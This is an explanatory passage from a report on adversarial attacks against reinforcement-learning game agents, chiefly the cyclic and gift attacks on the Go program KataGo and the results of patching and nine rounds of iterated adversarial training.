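The new adversary also beat the original runner, which had never been retrained, in 76% of games. The runner had apparently been easy to trip from the start, and the first adversary had found a different weakness. In rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a player who switches to scissors creates a new weakness. The result fits the hope that each round removes one weakness from a finite list, but we can't tell from a single round in one game how long the list is.

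### An informal attempt at more rounds

An intern at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where Gleave also worked, later ran many more rounds in the same game. The write-up is an informal draft that invites feedback, so its results deserve less weight than the published ones. The runner and its adversaries took turns training, and the turns grew longer so that each side would get closer to a best response.

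With one runner and one adversary, the advantage kept swinging to whichever side was training. When the runner also played the normal blocker in half its games, the swings died down after a while. In a third version with five adversaries as well as the normal blocker, the runner was generally losing by the end. The intern's explanation was that one network had to cope with six opponents, each with a network as large as its own. Adversaries from the one-adversary version also beat these runners easily, so training against more opponents had not helped here. (Czempin and Gleave later had more success with much larger groups.)

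Longer turns did not make the runner more robust either, and the adversaries kept finding new tricks, such as doing the splits, dropping onto their backs, and knocking the runner down with a hand.

The intern also counted how often the players touched. Some adversaries won by tripping the runner, and others won without touching it. This is relevant to the hopeful reading of the 2020 result but doesn't settle it, because the count combined runners from early and late in training. The wins without contact might all have come against runners with little hardening. The comparisons also used only policies from the training runs. Training a new adversary against each finished runner would have been a harder test.

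### Testing with the old attacker

The repaired runner did so well against its old adversary that the problem would have looked nearly solved if Gleave and colleagues had stopped testing there. Guo and colleagues, whose study Czempin and Gleave criticise, ran only that kind of test.

Guo and colleagues found that victims retrained against adversaries from a stronger method could also withstand adversaries from weaker ones, so the training carried over to attackers the victims had not met. But all of these adversaries had been built to beat the original victims, and the stronger method might have succeeded again if it had been rerun against the retrained ones.

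Another study that Czempin and Gleave discuss falls somewhere in between. Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) trained simulated robots against a group of adversaries that disturbed their surroundings, then tested each robot against adversaries from other training runs. These adversaries were new to the robot, so it could not have memorised their behaviour. But they had not been trained against that robot, so they could not have learned its particular weaknesses.

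Reusing an old attacker is convenient because it already exists once the retraining is over, and the drop in its win rate makes a clear result. The time needed to train a new one is a weaker excuse, at least for games of this size, since Gleave and colleagues trained an adversary with only about eight hours of modest computing.

### Attackers who are not even in the game

An attacker can control bystanders instead of the victim's opponent. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied this in games with several parties in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Most of their experiments used small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. The victims fought an army controlled by the game's own software, while the attacker moved neutral units nearby that could not directly harm them. Other experiments used a driving simulator, where the attacker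 controlled some of the other cars. The table shows how often the victims succeeded at their task.

| Victims' task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One soldier against one | 100% | 4% |
| One large machine against 30 small creatures | 100% | 10% |
| Eight soldiers against eight | 95% | 8% |
| Mixed team of ten against ten | 96% | 0% |
| Three cars on a motorway | 100% | 12% |
| One car at a junction | 72% | 28% |

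The StarCraft victims had trained with bystanders that moved at random, which evidently did little to prepare them for bystanders trying to make them fail. Random noise was also a poor substitute for an attacker in the robot experiments. Peng and colleagues also found that victims with harder tasks were easier to attack, perhaps because they had less margin for error.

The researchers then tried several defences, including CAMP, which was designed to protect agents when an attacker alters their observations. It barely helped in the one-soldier battle, where the victim still won only 6% of the time. At the junction, it raised the car's success rate from 28% to 44%. Protection against small errors in what an agent senses seems to work poorly against an attacker who changes what is really there.

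Ordinary retraining had a more mixed result. Peng and colleagues froze three adversarial bystanders and retrained the victims against them. The victims' win rate under attack rose from zero to 80%, but without an attack it fell from 95% to 35%. Part of that drop may have been avoidable. Peng and colleagues do not mention mixing normal games into the retraining, and the adversary-only runner of 2020 shows that leaving them out can hurt normal play. They also report that the retraining never stabilized, and their text and table name different battle maps for the experiment, so the exact figures need some caution.

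The 80% figure also comes from tests against the old attackers. Peng and colleagues do not report testing the retrained victims against new attacks, so the true protection could be much lower.

Peng and colleagues did retrain the attackers against one defence, PATROL, which Guo and colleagues published in 2023. PATROL treats defence as a Stackelberg game and was designed for contests between two players. In the one-soldier battle, it raised the victim's win rate under attack from 4% to 82%, with almost no loss when there was no attack. After the attackers were retrained, the win rate under attack fell to 38%. Peng and colleagues describe this as a collapse, but they had also changed what they call the "adversarial density", apparently the number of attackers, so retraining may not account for the whole drop. The 38% is still far better than the undefended soldier's 4%, although that comparison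 is rough for the same reason.

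## What happened when a Go program was patched against a known attack?

Gleave had expected programs that search ahead to be much harder to fool than the simulated wrestlers and runners. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, searches ahead, and Go enthusiasts and professionals had used it since 2019 without exposing the weaknesses that Wang and colleagues found. KataGo's developer then patched it several times, and researchers trained a new attacker after each patch.

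### How Go works and how KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group, however large, and removes it from the board. At the end, the player who controls more of the board wins.

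A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it. The opponent would have to fill both eyes, and a stone placed in either one would have no liberties. A group that cannot avoid capture is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. Much of the skill in Go lies in judging early which groups are alive.

KataGo makes these judgements with a neural network whose two main outputs are a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search then checks these initial estimates. It follows a promising line of moves until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, runs the network on that position, and uses the result to update its estimates for the moves that led there. Each repetition of these steps is called a visit.

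Without search, KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, it is much stronger than the best humans. Search can correct an error in the network's initial evaluation, but only if it looks far enough ahead to reach a position that the network correctly evaluates as dangerous.

### An exploit that a simple rule closed

Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary using 20.4 GPU-days of computing (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), which was 0.13% of what they estimate KataGo's own training used. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo without search, by getting it to pass too early.

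A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players would then agree on which of the remaining stones are dead, but KataGo was playing under a set of computer Go rules that counts every stone still on the board. The adversary secured one corner and left a few stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory. KataGo passed without first capturing those stones, so it got no points for the territory around them. The adversary then passed too and won.

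Wang and colleagues patched the program with a hard-coded rule that lets it pass only when all its remaining legal moves lie inside territory that the opponent can no longer take. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The rule had little effect on normal play. Against the unpatched program, the patched one won 456 of 1,000 games without search and 461 of 1,000 with 2,048 search visits.

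This exploit was easy to close because it depended on a single action, passing, and the program can check exactly when passing is safe. When Wang and colleagues trained a new adversary against the patched program, the adversary won with a different exploit and never by the passing trick.

### The cyclic attack

The new adversary first builds a group of stones that KataGo will try to surround. As KataGo does so, its stones join into a ring. The adversary meanwhile surrounds the ring from the outside and fills its liberties one at a time, until it can capture the whole ring with a single move. *Cyclic attack*, an online collection of games from FAR AI, a non-profit institute where several of the researchers worked, includes many that the adversary won by more than 100 points.

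KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, which has few liberties. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur would find this defence almost every time. But KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often lowers that estimate only one move before it loses the ring.

This adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimated at 14% of KataGo's own training and Tseng and colleagues later re-estimated at 10%. Using only 600 visits, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search made the attack harder, as Gleave had expected, but not by enough to be a practical defence. The adversary still won 82% of 50 games when KataGo used a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

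Human amateurs beat this adversary, so its wins come from a specific flaw in KataGo.

People can also learn the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer assistance, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat several other leading Go programs. The team needed gray-box access and a large amount of computing to find the exploit, but Pelrine could use it without either.

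### Training on positions from the attack

The cyclic attack is harder to prevent with a few lines of code. The error lies in how KataGo's network evaluates whether a group is safe, and it can arise many moves before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, therefore tried to correct it through training.

From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Wu kept the share small to protect KataGo's strength in normal games. He wrote the positions by hand, based on the adversary's games, and KataGo played both sides so the network could learn from what happened to the ring. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. It needs fewer games than playing against the adversary from an empty board, because every game starts near the critical moment, but someone must understand the attack well enough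 to write the positions.

There was good reason to expect this to work. KataGo already started some self-play games from positions that seldom arise in self-play, and Wu had used this method to correct its play in the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult opening. However, an attacker, unlike a fixed opening, can look for a new variation after KataGo has learned the old one.

The training worked well against the original adversary. According to FAR AI's *Early adversarial training*, the network KataGo released in May 2023 won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94.1%) against that adversary without any search. With just 32 visits of search, the network won all 50 games in a test by Wang and colleagues.

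Wang and colleagues then resumed training the old adversary, this time against the patched networks. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 188 of 400 games (47%) against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 33%. The attack was still cyclic, but the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side.

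The patch gave some protection. The retuned adversary won about half as often as the original had against the unpatched program, and Wang and colleagues found that each gain in its win rate took more computing than before. They thought it plausible that, with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo could take too much computing to be practical.

### More training and a narrower attack

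The next tests suggest that more of the same training was not enough. Wu added more positions as online players found other versions of the attack, and the share of games starting from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent. By December 2023, KataGo had received 3.3 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network.

Tseng and colleagues again started from an existing cyclic adversary. They trained it for several months, regularly switching its opponent to the latest KataGo network so that it trained against the newest repairs. The resulting adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and 27% at 65,536 visits.

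This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring in every game, whereas the original had varied it. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the training had blocked many versions of the attack, leaving fewer that still worked. That would help explain why Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy the attack at 512 visits. In the game he won, he played a move that threatened to capture a valuable string of stones attached to the ring and also took away one of the ring's liberties. FAR AI's *Positional adversarial training* suggests that the attack works best when the last threat looks like a natural move made for another purpose.

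### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the December 2023 network had weaknesses unrelated to rings. They took an early version of the original adversary, saved before it had learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against this network. It learned what they call the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

The attack makes use of a rule against endless repetition. Under the positional superko rule, no player may make a move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The attack then works as follows:

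1. The adversary leaves a group inside KataGo's territory. The group is dead, because it has only one eye and KataGo can stop it from making another.
2. KataGo plays a pointless move beside this group that lets the adversary capture two of its stones.
3. The adversary captures them. KataGo would normally take one stone back, but doing so would recreate an earlier position, so the superko rule forbids it.
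4. KataGo has to play elsewhere. The adversary uses its next move to make a second eye, and the dead group comes back to life.

In one game that FAR AI describes, KataGo's estimated chance of winning had reached 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and kept repeating the offer. At move 344, the same mistake revived a whole group at the top of the board. KataGo still appeared to be ahead, but at move 366 it repeated the mistake on the left side and lost the lead permanently.

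A human could avoid this by not offering the stones. KataGo's error is especially odd because the network had trained with superko rules and receives an input that marks the moves they forbid. Offering the stones would not have helped KataGo even without those rules.

More search protects well against this attack, and the adversary's win rate falls sharply above 1,024 visits. Pelrine reproduced the attack against KataGo at one visit but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits. He and his colleagues think the attack works only if KataGo considers the area important enough to play there but doesn't search it thoroughly enough to see what follows.

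Training on cyclic positions evidently had not taught KataGo to handle the gift attack, a different kind of trap. The training probably had not created this weakness either, because Wu found that older KataGo networks also misjudged positions from the attack.

Tseng and colleagues had to intervene several times to get the gift adversary to learn. At one stage it was dragging many games out to the 900-move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. They worried that it would learn to stall in positions that looked like wins but weren't, so they counted games that reached the limit as losses and later penalised them even more heavily. A less persistent team might have given up and wrongly concluded that KataGo had no such weakness.

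### Another patch and a bigger ring

Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another cyclic adversary against the May 2024 network, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network and training it for only 293 more GPU-days. It won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The main visible difference was a larger, more oblong ring. Pelrine found this version much easier to copy, and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

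In the table, the attacker's share of compute is its total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it was built on, as a percentage of the compute used to train KataGo up to the network it attacked. The last column counts only the additional training for each attack. Most of the figures come from Tseng and colleagues, and the 100,000-visit result comes from Wang and colleagues.

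| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker wins | Attacker's share of compute | Additional GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% | 2,223 |
| June 2022, unpatched | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% | 10% | same attacker |
| May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% | 1,155 |
| May 2023 | Retuned cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% | same attacker |
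| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% | 1,697 |
| December 2023 | Narrow cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% | 1,098 |
| December 2023 | Narrow cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% | same attacker |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% | 293 |
| May 2024 | Large-ring cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% | same attacker |

At 4,096 visits, the cyclic attackers' win rate fell to 47% after the first patch, then rose to 65% and 75%. Each figure measures only what one particular attacker achieved, so the rise doesn't show that KataGo was becoming easier to exploit. At 65,536 visits, the large-ring adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network, even though it had trained against a later one. The narrow adversary had won 27%, so that network was more vulnerable than the earlier test had indicated.

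Although the last attack took little training, Tseng and colleagues doubt that the May 2024 network was inherently easier to exploit. They think the narrow adversary learned slowly because its training schedule was long and it happened to find a version of the attack that was hard to improve. The large-ring adversary was still improving when they stopped training it, so it would probably have won more often with more training.

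### What does "92% with 8% of the compute" mean?

Summarising these results, Tseng and colleagues say that retuning the original cyclic adversary raised its win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the compute that went into the defence. They don't say which KataGo network this was or how many visits it used.

Their compute estimates suggest that the adversary was the large-ring one. KataGo's training had used 23,099 GPU-days by the last network before the patching began and 41,511 by the May 2024 network, an increase of 18,412. The original cyclic adversary had used 2,223 GPU-days and the large-ring adversary a total of 3,671, a difference of 1,448, which is 7.9% of KataGo's increase. The same calculation gives 41% for the attack on the May 2023 network and 22% for the cyclic attack on the December 2023 network, so neither of those fits. If it was the large-ring adversary,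 the 92% presumably comes from a test with fewer than 4,096 visits, since that adversary won only 75% of games at that level.

The 8% figure makes the defence seem to have used more compute than it did, because the 18,412 GPU-days cover all of KataGo's training during that period, and nearly all of that was ordinary self-play that would have happened anyway. At most a few tenths of a percent of the games started from the special positions. If those games took about as much compute as the others, the patches used perhaps 100 GPU-days or less, while the attacker used more than ten times as much.

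So Wu's patches were cheap, and each one worked against the attacks it was based on. But they did not protect KataGo from the next attack, and Wu could compose new positions only after somebody had found a new exploit. A larger share of adversarial games might have given better protection, at some risk to KataGo's normal play. (Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share in a separate nine-round experiment.)

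### KataGo's newer networks

The latest network targeted in the published attacks dates from May 2024, and it was not quite KataGo's strongest even then. KataGo had begun releasing a larger type of network that month, but Tseng and colleagues left it out because they would have had to update their modified version of the software first.

KataGo has continued to train since then. Its latest major release added support for transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, and its release notes describe them as generally much stronger for the same amount of computation. Nobody appears to have published a new attack on any of the 2025 or 2026 networks, including the transformers. But there also seems to be no published report of a serious attempt that failed, so the lack of published attacks does not show that these networks are robust. The new architecture alone is little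 reassurance, because a transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained for their own research also lost to a cyclic attack.

In 2026 the professional Shin Jin-seo surprised many followers of computer Go by winning two games out of three against KataGo with a two-stone head start, which they had thought too small for any human. He apparently won through ordinary good play, so the result is evidence about KataGo's general strength, not about whether the old exploits, or new ones, still work.

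## Did nine rounds of attack and retraining exhaust the exploits?

Wu had patched KataGo by hand, one exploit at a time. Tseng and colleagues automated the process by alternately training one network to find exploits and another, the victim, to resist them. If KataGo had only a limited number of weaknesses, enough rounds might remove them all. The team ran out of computing budget after nine rounds, when the last attacker still won 59% of its games against the last victim at 4,096 visits.

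### How the loop worked

The starting victim, v0, was the unpatched KataGo network of June 2022. The starting adversary, a0, was the original cyclic adversary, which beat that network in 97% of games. In each round of iterated adversarial training, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest frozen adversary and the rest against itself, until its win rate against the adversary levelled off. The adversary then trained against the new victim until it won most of its games at a chosen number of visits or used up its compute allowance.

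Victim v1 trained against adversary a0, adversary a1 trained against v1, and the series ended with v9 and a9. No victim trained against a9, which served as a final test.

Tseng and colleagues gave the attacks a much larger share of the training than Wu had, because they cared more about robustness than about playing strength. In preliminary experiments, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when self-play made up 80% or less of the training data, and it learned to resist the adversary more slowly when self-play made up 95% or more. They settled on 90% self-play data. Self-play supplies about that share when it makes up 82% of the games, because a self-play game yields twice as much data as a game against the adversary, where the victim learns only from its own moves.

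The victim also played whole games against the adversary, so nobody had to write positions by hand.

Retraining made the network somewhat weaker at Go. Tseng and colleagues estimate that v9 is 107 points weaker than the original network on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess and Go players. The original won 66% of their direct games at 4,096 visits. Both are far stronger than any human.

The rules for ending the adversary's turn were looser. The adversary usually began against a victim that searched very little, and the experimenters doubled the victim's visits whenever the adversary won 75% of its training games (later 90% at higher visit counts). In the first two rounds they stopped at 1,024 visits, where games had become slow to generate. By round six they no longer expected to reach 1,024 and instead planned to train each adversary for about 250 million steps. The last column of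 the table gives the most visits each victim used while its adversary trained against it.

| Round | Retraining the victim (GPU-days) | Retraining the adversary (GPU-days) | Victim's highest visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
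| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

The adversaries in rounds five to eight never trained against a victim with more than 64 visits. Tseng and colleagues are not sure how much a victim learns from opponents this weak, so fewer than nine of the rounds may have been useful.

### Every attacker against every victim

Tseng and colleagues then played each adversary against each victim, with the victim at 4, 16 and 256 visits. The results form a grid with a row for every adversary and a column for every victim. Its top left corner shows what the cells mean:

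| | v0 | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | fresh attack | attack just trained on | older attack | older attack |
| **a1** | newer attack on older victim | fresh attack | attack just trained on | older attack |
| **a2** | newer attack on older victim | newer attack on older victim | fresh attack | attack just trained on |
| **a3** | newer attack on older victim | newer attack on older victim | newer attack on older victim | fresh attack |

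A developer who looked only at the cells just to the right of the diagonal would see nine successes in a row. At 256 visits, each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it trained on in more than 95% of games. The cells further right show that victims also kept beating the adversaries of earlier rounds. The victim's training algorithm draws on a store of recent games, which was big enough to hold every earlier round. Tseng and colleagues had not planned this, but they think it helped the victims retain what they had learned.

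On the grid's diagonal, the adversary usually won when the victim had 16 visits or fewer, and in some rounds it also won at 256. New adversaries could also beat old victims, as the lower left of the grid shows. An adversary's store of games was smaller and lost all the data from the previous round, so the adversary was probably not just reusing old tricks. The later retraining probably did not create the weaknesses that these new attacks exploited, because older victims had them too.

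Even when retraining worked, the victims seldom reached a 100% win rate, although these adversaries otherwise play so badly that amateurs beat them. In round one, the victim's results levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the team continued training for another 47 in the hope of a perfect record. At four visits, the victims still lost many games to adversaries they had trained against.

Throughout the last defensive round, v9 won about 97% of its training games at 300 visits, while its win rate at eight visits rose from 49% to 74%. This suggests that the network was still learning to recognise the danger without relying on search, which had until then compensated for its errors.

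### The ninth attacker

The final adversary, a9, won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had never trained against v9 at more than 512 visits, so the attack still worked when v9 searched 128 times as much as it had during a9's training.

Tseng and colleagues also report a 90% win rate for this adversary in their introduction, but they don't give the visit count. The figure must come from a test well below 4,096 visits, probably at 512, because that was the most the adversary had trained against.

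FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes a game against v9 at 65,536 visits in which the adversary completes a small diamond of four stones near the centre by move 39. The adversary lets v9 surround the diamond with a ring, which is complete by move 80. Over the next hundred moves, the adversary slowly encloses the ring. By move 193 the ring can no longer escape, and the adversary captures it at move 231.

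Every adversary in the series used some form of the cyclic attack. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth to sixth claimed territory and let the victim come in and cut off the inner group. The seventh and eighth built the inner group around kos, shapes where players can keep recapturing a single stone. The ninth also began with kos, then switched to the diamond.

A person who knew how to beat one of these attacks would almost certainly know how to beat them all, but the victims evidently had to learn each version separately. So the nine rounds did not exhaust even this one family of exploits. They also never produced anything like the gift attack, so they are little evidence of how many other families there are.

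### Attackers from outside the loop

The ninth adversary built on the training of eight predecessors against earlier versions of the victim, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. Tseng and colleagues therefore also trained an adversary that had no contact with v1 to v8. Like the gift adversary, it started from the early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned the cyclic attack, then trained directly against v9.

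It found a cyclic attack anyway. The team calls this attacker the atari adversary because it leaves many of its own stones in atari, the Go term for having only one liberty left. The attack relies on a bamboo joint, a shape in which two pairs of stones face each other with two empty points between them. The shape is strong in ordinary games because if the opponent plays on one of these points, the owner can play on the other and stay connected.

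The adversary gets v9 to build bamboo joints into a large ring. It then surrounds the ring, fills most of its liberties and plays into a joint. Connecting is the normal reply, but here it uses up one of the ring's last liberties. In FAR AI's example, v9 connects at moves 218 and 220, makes the fatal mistake at move 222, and loses the ring on the next move. It could have captured one of the adversary's stones in atari instead. A human would only need to avoid filling the ring's last liberty.

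This adversary won 81% of its games against v9 when v9 used 512 visits, and 4% when v9 used 4,096. The adversary's entire training took 1,401 GPU-days, just under 5% of the compute used to train v9.

Tseng and colleagues expected a stronger attack if they started from the finished cyclic adversary instead of the early version. The resulting "stall" adversary, which passes on its first few moves, took another 211 GPU-days to train. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096, so changing the starting point made almost no difference at high visits. When it plays Black, it also depends on a default setting that stops KataGo from passing in reply and winning at once. FAR AI thinks that an adversary trained without this setting would have found some other cyclic attack.

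These adversaries did not beat v9 because they searched more, although they search 600 positions per move, slightly more than v9's 512. When Tseng and colleagues reduced the adversaries' search, the atari adversary still won 13% of its games with no search at all, and the stall adversary won as often with 64 positions per move as with 600.

### Did the retraining help?

The experiment can be called a failure because v9 does not meet the definition of human robustness that Tseng and colleagues themselves propose. Three attackers trained after the defence all beat v9 at 512 visits, where it is superhuman in ordinary play, and an amateur would have avoided the mistakes that lost it those games.

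But the same attackers' results also provide evidence that the retraining helped. The original adversary still won most of its games when the undefended network used ten million visits, whereas the two attackers from outside the loop rarely beat v9 when it used 4,096. Extra visits helped v9 against the atari adversary at least as much as they helped it against a copy of itself, as the team's third definition, inference-compute robustness, requires. But they helped much less against a9, and the definition is based on the worst case, so v9 does not meet it.

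The evidence from training compute is mixed. The atari adversary needed slightly more than four times as much compute to get results against v9 at 1,024 visits as at 256, mostly because each training game took longer. The original adversary's attack, by contrast, had carried over to high visits almost as soon as it appeared. But at 256 visits, the atari adversary was winning more than 60% of its games after 500 GPU-days, which is less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat the undefended network. This suggests that the nine rounds had not made v9 much harder to exploit at 256 visits. It doesn't show that v9 was easier to exploit, because some of the speed may come from training settings that the team had improved in the meantime.

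Some of the protection also extended to an attack that v9 had not trained against. The narrow cyclic adversary, which had trained against KataGo's own patched networks, won 65% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, but 5% against v9. a9 had not trained against KataGo's patched networks, yet it won 36% of its games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The loop may therefore have given broader protection than Wu's patches, although a9 had also trained with more compute than the narrow adversary. FAR AI's *Beyond the Board* concludes that the victims' robustness does not transfer to unseen adversaries, which seems too strong, at least for those that had not trained against v9.

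Each victim from v1 to v4 resisted the narrow adversary better than the one before, but later victims showed no further improvement. This may be because retraining of this kind soon reaches its limit, or because the later adversaries were too weak for the victims to learn much from them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Victims that only looked safe

For part of the experiment, the loop seemed to be working. The adversaries a5, a6 and a8 did poorly against their own victims when those victims had 16 or more visits. If the team had run out of compute after round six or eight, it could have reported that retraining had made KataGo hard to attack and cited a failed attack as evidence.

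Then a9 beat every victim in the series at 4,096 visits, including v5, v6 and v8. Tseng and colleagues conclude that these three were probably no more robust than v9. They think the earlier adversaries kept refining the first attack that had some success instead of searching for a better one.

Short training runs explain some of this, since a6 and a8 each had only about 300 GPU-days. But a5 had 862 GPU-days and got no further than 32 visits, while a1 had reached 1,024 visits with 238. v5, v6 and v8 may still have been harder to attack, in that exploits took longer to find. The success of a9 shows that the weaknesses existed, but not that they were easy to find, because a9 had several more rounds of training.

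The training runs were hard to predict. The team meant to stop a7 after 200 million steps, but at 190 million its win rate began to climb faster, so they let it continue to 372 million. In round four, the adversary won about 3% of its games at 64 visits and showed no sign of improving. More practice against a half-trained victim raised its win rate only to 5%. It made progress when the team restarted it against the finished victim at four visits. The original cyclic adversary had made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found an attack that worked at high visits.

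The atari adversary's 4% at 4,096 visits is therefore hard to interpret. Its progress had stalled by the end of training, but Tseng and colleagues point out that the curve would look the same whether the adversary had reached its limit or was about to improve suddenly. They also can't predict which attacks will keep working against more search. Six of their adversaries against KataGo networks were trained at no more than 512 visits. The narrow cyclic, large-ring and a9 adversaries kept winning at high visits, while the gift, atari and stall adversaries did not. Of the team's two possible explanations, differences in starting point and training schedule do not fit all six cases, but differences in total compute do. The three adversaries that kept winning had each used at least 3,671 GPU-days, including the training of the adversaries they were built on, while the other three had each used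 at most about 2,400. Six cases are too few to settle this, but if compute is the reason, the atari adversary might have done better at high visits with more training.

One way to judge a failed search is to ask how often the same method fails on a victim that does have a weakness. Here there is a rough answer. All nine retrained victims were exploitable, and in three of the nine rounds the adversary trained for the purpose made little headway. Suppose somebody thinks a new victim is equally likely to be vulnerable or safe, and that a search misses a real weakness one time in three. After one failed search, the chance that the victim is vulnerable is

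(1/2 × 1/3) / (1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/4

A one-in-four chance of a serious flaw is not very reassuring, and the real figure is probably higher, because there is little reason to start from even odds after nine vulnerable victims in a row. Repeated searches would also be less informative if they all tend to get stuck in the same place.

### What attack and defence cost

Tseng and colleagues report that the attacking side of the loop used 5,114 GPU-days of compute, 18 times the 282 used by the defending side. The ratio compares the compute needed to find an exploit with the compute needed to learn to resist it once it is known. It does not show that defenders have the advantage, because the victim needs adversaries to train against, so whoever runs such a loop must supply the compute for both sides.

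The ratio is also imprecise. The 5,114 GPU-days include a9, which no victim trained against, and without it the ratio is about 15. The 238 GPU-days for a1 are an estimate of what a properly configured run would have taken, and the real run took 703. The team also thinks it could have used 420 fewer GPU-days in round four by skipping the half-trained victim. Most importantly, the experimenters decided when each adversary had trained for long enough, so a different team could have got a very different ratio.

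The percentages need similar care. The compute behind v9 breaks down as follows:

| Part of v9's total | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo's ordinary training up to June 2022 | 21,681 |
| Original cyclic adversary | 2,223 |
| Adversaries a1 to a8 | 4,109 |
| Retraining the victim in nine rounds | 282 |
| Total (differs from the sum by rounding) | 28,296 |

More than three quarters of v9's total compute went into teaching KataGo to play Go. The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of that total, but 32% of the 4,391 used for the nine rounds of defence. a9 took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of v9's total, but 6,332 of those are counted in both totals because v9 and a9 both depended on the earlier adversaries. The additional training for a9 took the other 1,005.

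Tseng and colleagues take their results as a sign that attackers have the advantage. This seems right for a victim that isn't updated once it is in use, at least at moderate levels of search. An attacker who already had the original cyclic adversary would need 211 GPU-days for the stall attack, less than the defenders used for retraining alone and about a twentieth of what they used for the nine rounds.

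The balance is less clear if the developers can retrain after a defeat. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* calls defending against any fixed attack "quick and easy", and the defence took fewer than 40 GPU-days in seven of the nine rounds. Developers can then leave their opponents to find the exploits. But they must first lose some games, work out why, and obtain the attacker or enough of its games to train on.

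Nobody knows how much training an outsider's adversary would need to beat v9 at 4,096 visits or more. The only adversary that won regularly there was a9, which had inherited all the training of a1 to a8. KataGo's old networks are public, so an attacker could practise on a similar series of earlier versions. If the developers of another system kept its earlier versions secret, an attacker would have to start from something closer to the atari adversary, which had stopped improving.

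## Why do new exploits survive the retraining?

In the nine-round experiment, each victim learned to beat the attacks it trained on, but a new attacker could still find another way to win. The remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If victims forget how to beat earlier attacks, they need to retain more of their training. If they can't generalize from one attack to similar ones, they need many more examples, or a network that learns more from each example.

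### Going in circles

Rock-paper-scissors shows how retraining can go on forever without achieving anything. Suppose each side trains only against the other's latest version, and the first victim, v0, always plays rock. The first adversary, a0, learns to play paper. The victim retrains and becomes v1, which plays scissors. Adversary a1 then plays rock, v2 plays paper, a2 plays scissors, and v3 plays rock, just as v0 did.

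Each version of the victim loses every game to the next adversary, so its exploitability is 1, the worst possible. Over a full cycle, the victim plays each move a third of the time, which is the only mixture that no opponent can exploit. But developers would deploy only the latest version. Czempin and Gleave, citing Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), note that self-play can get stuck in the same way.

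A cycle leaves a recognisable pattern when every adversary plays every victim:

| | v0 (rock) | v1 (scissors) | v2 (paper) | v3 (rock) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a0 (paper)** | adversary wins | victim wins | tie | adversary wins |
| **a1 (rock)** | tie | adversary wins | victim wins | tie |
| **a2 (scissors)** | victim wins | tie | adversary wins | victim wins |

The oldest adversary beats v3 because the victim has lost its defence against paper. The newest adversary, a2, cannot beat v0 or v1.

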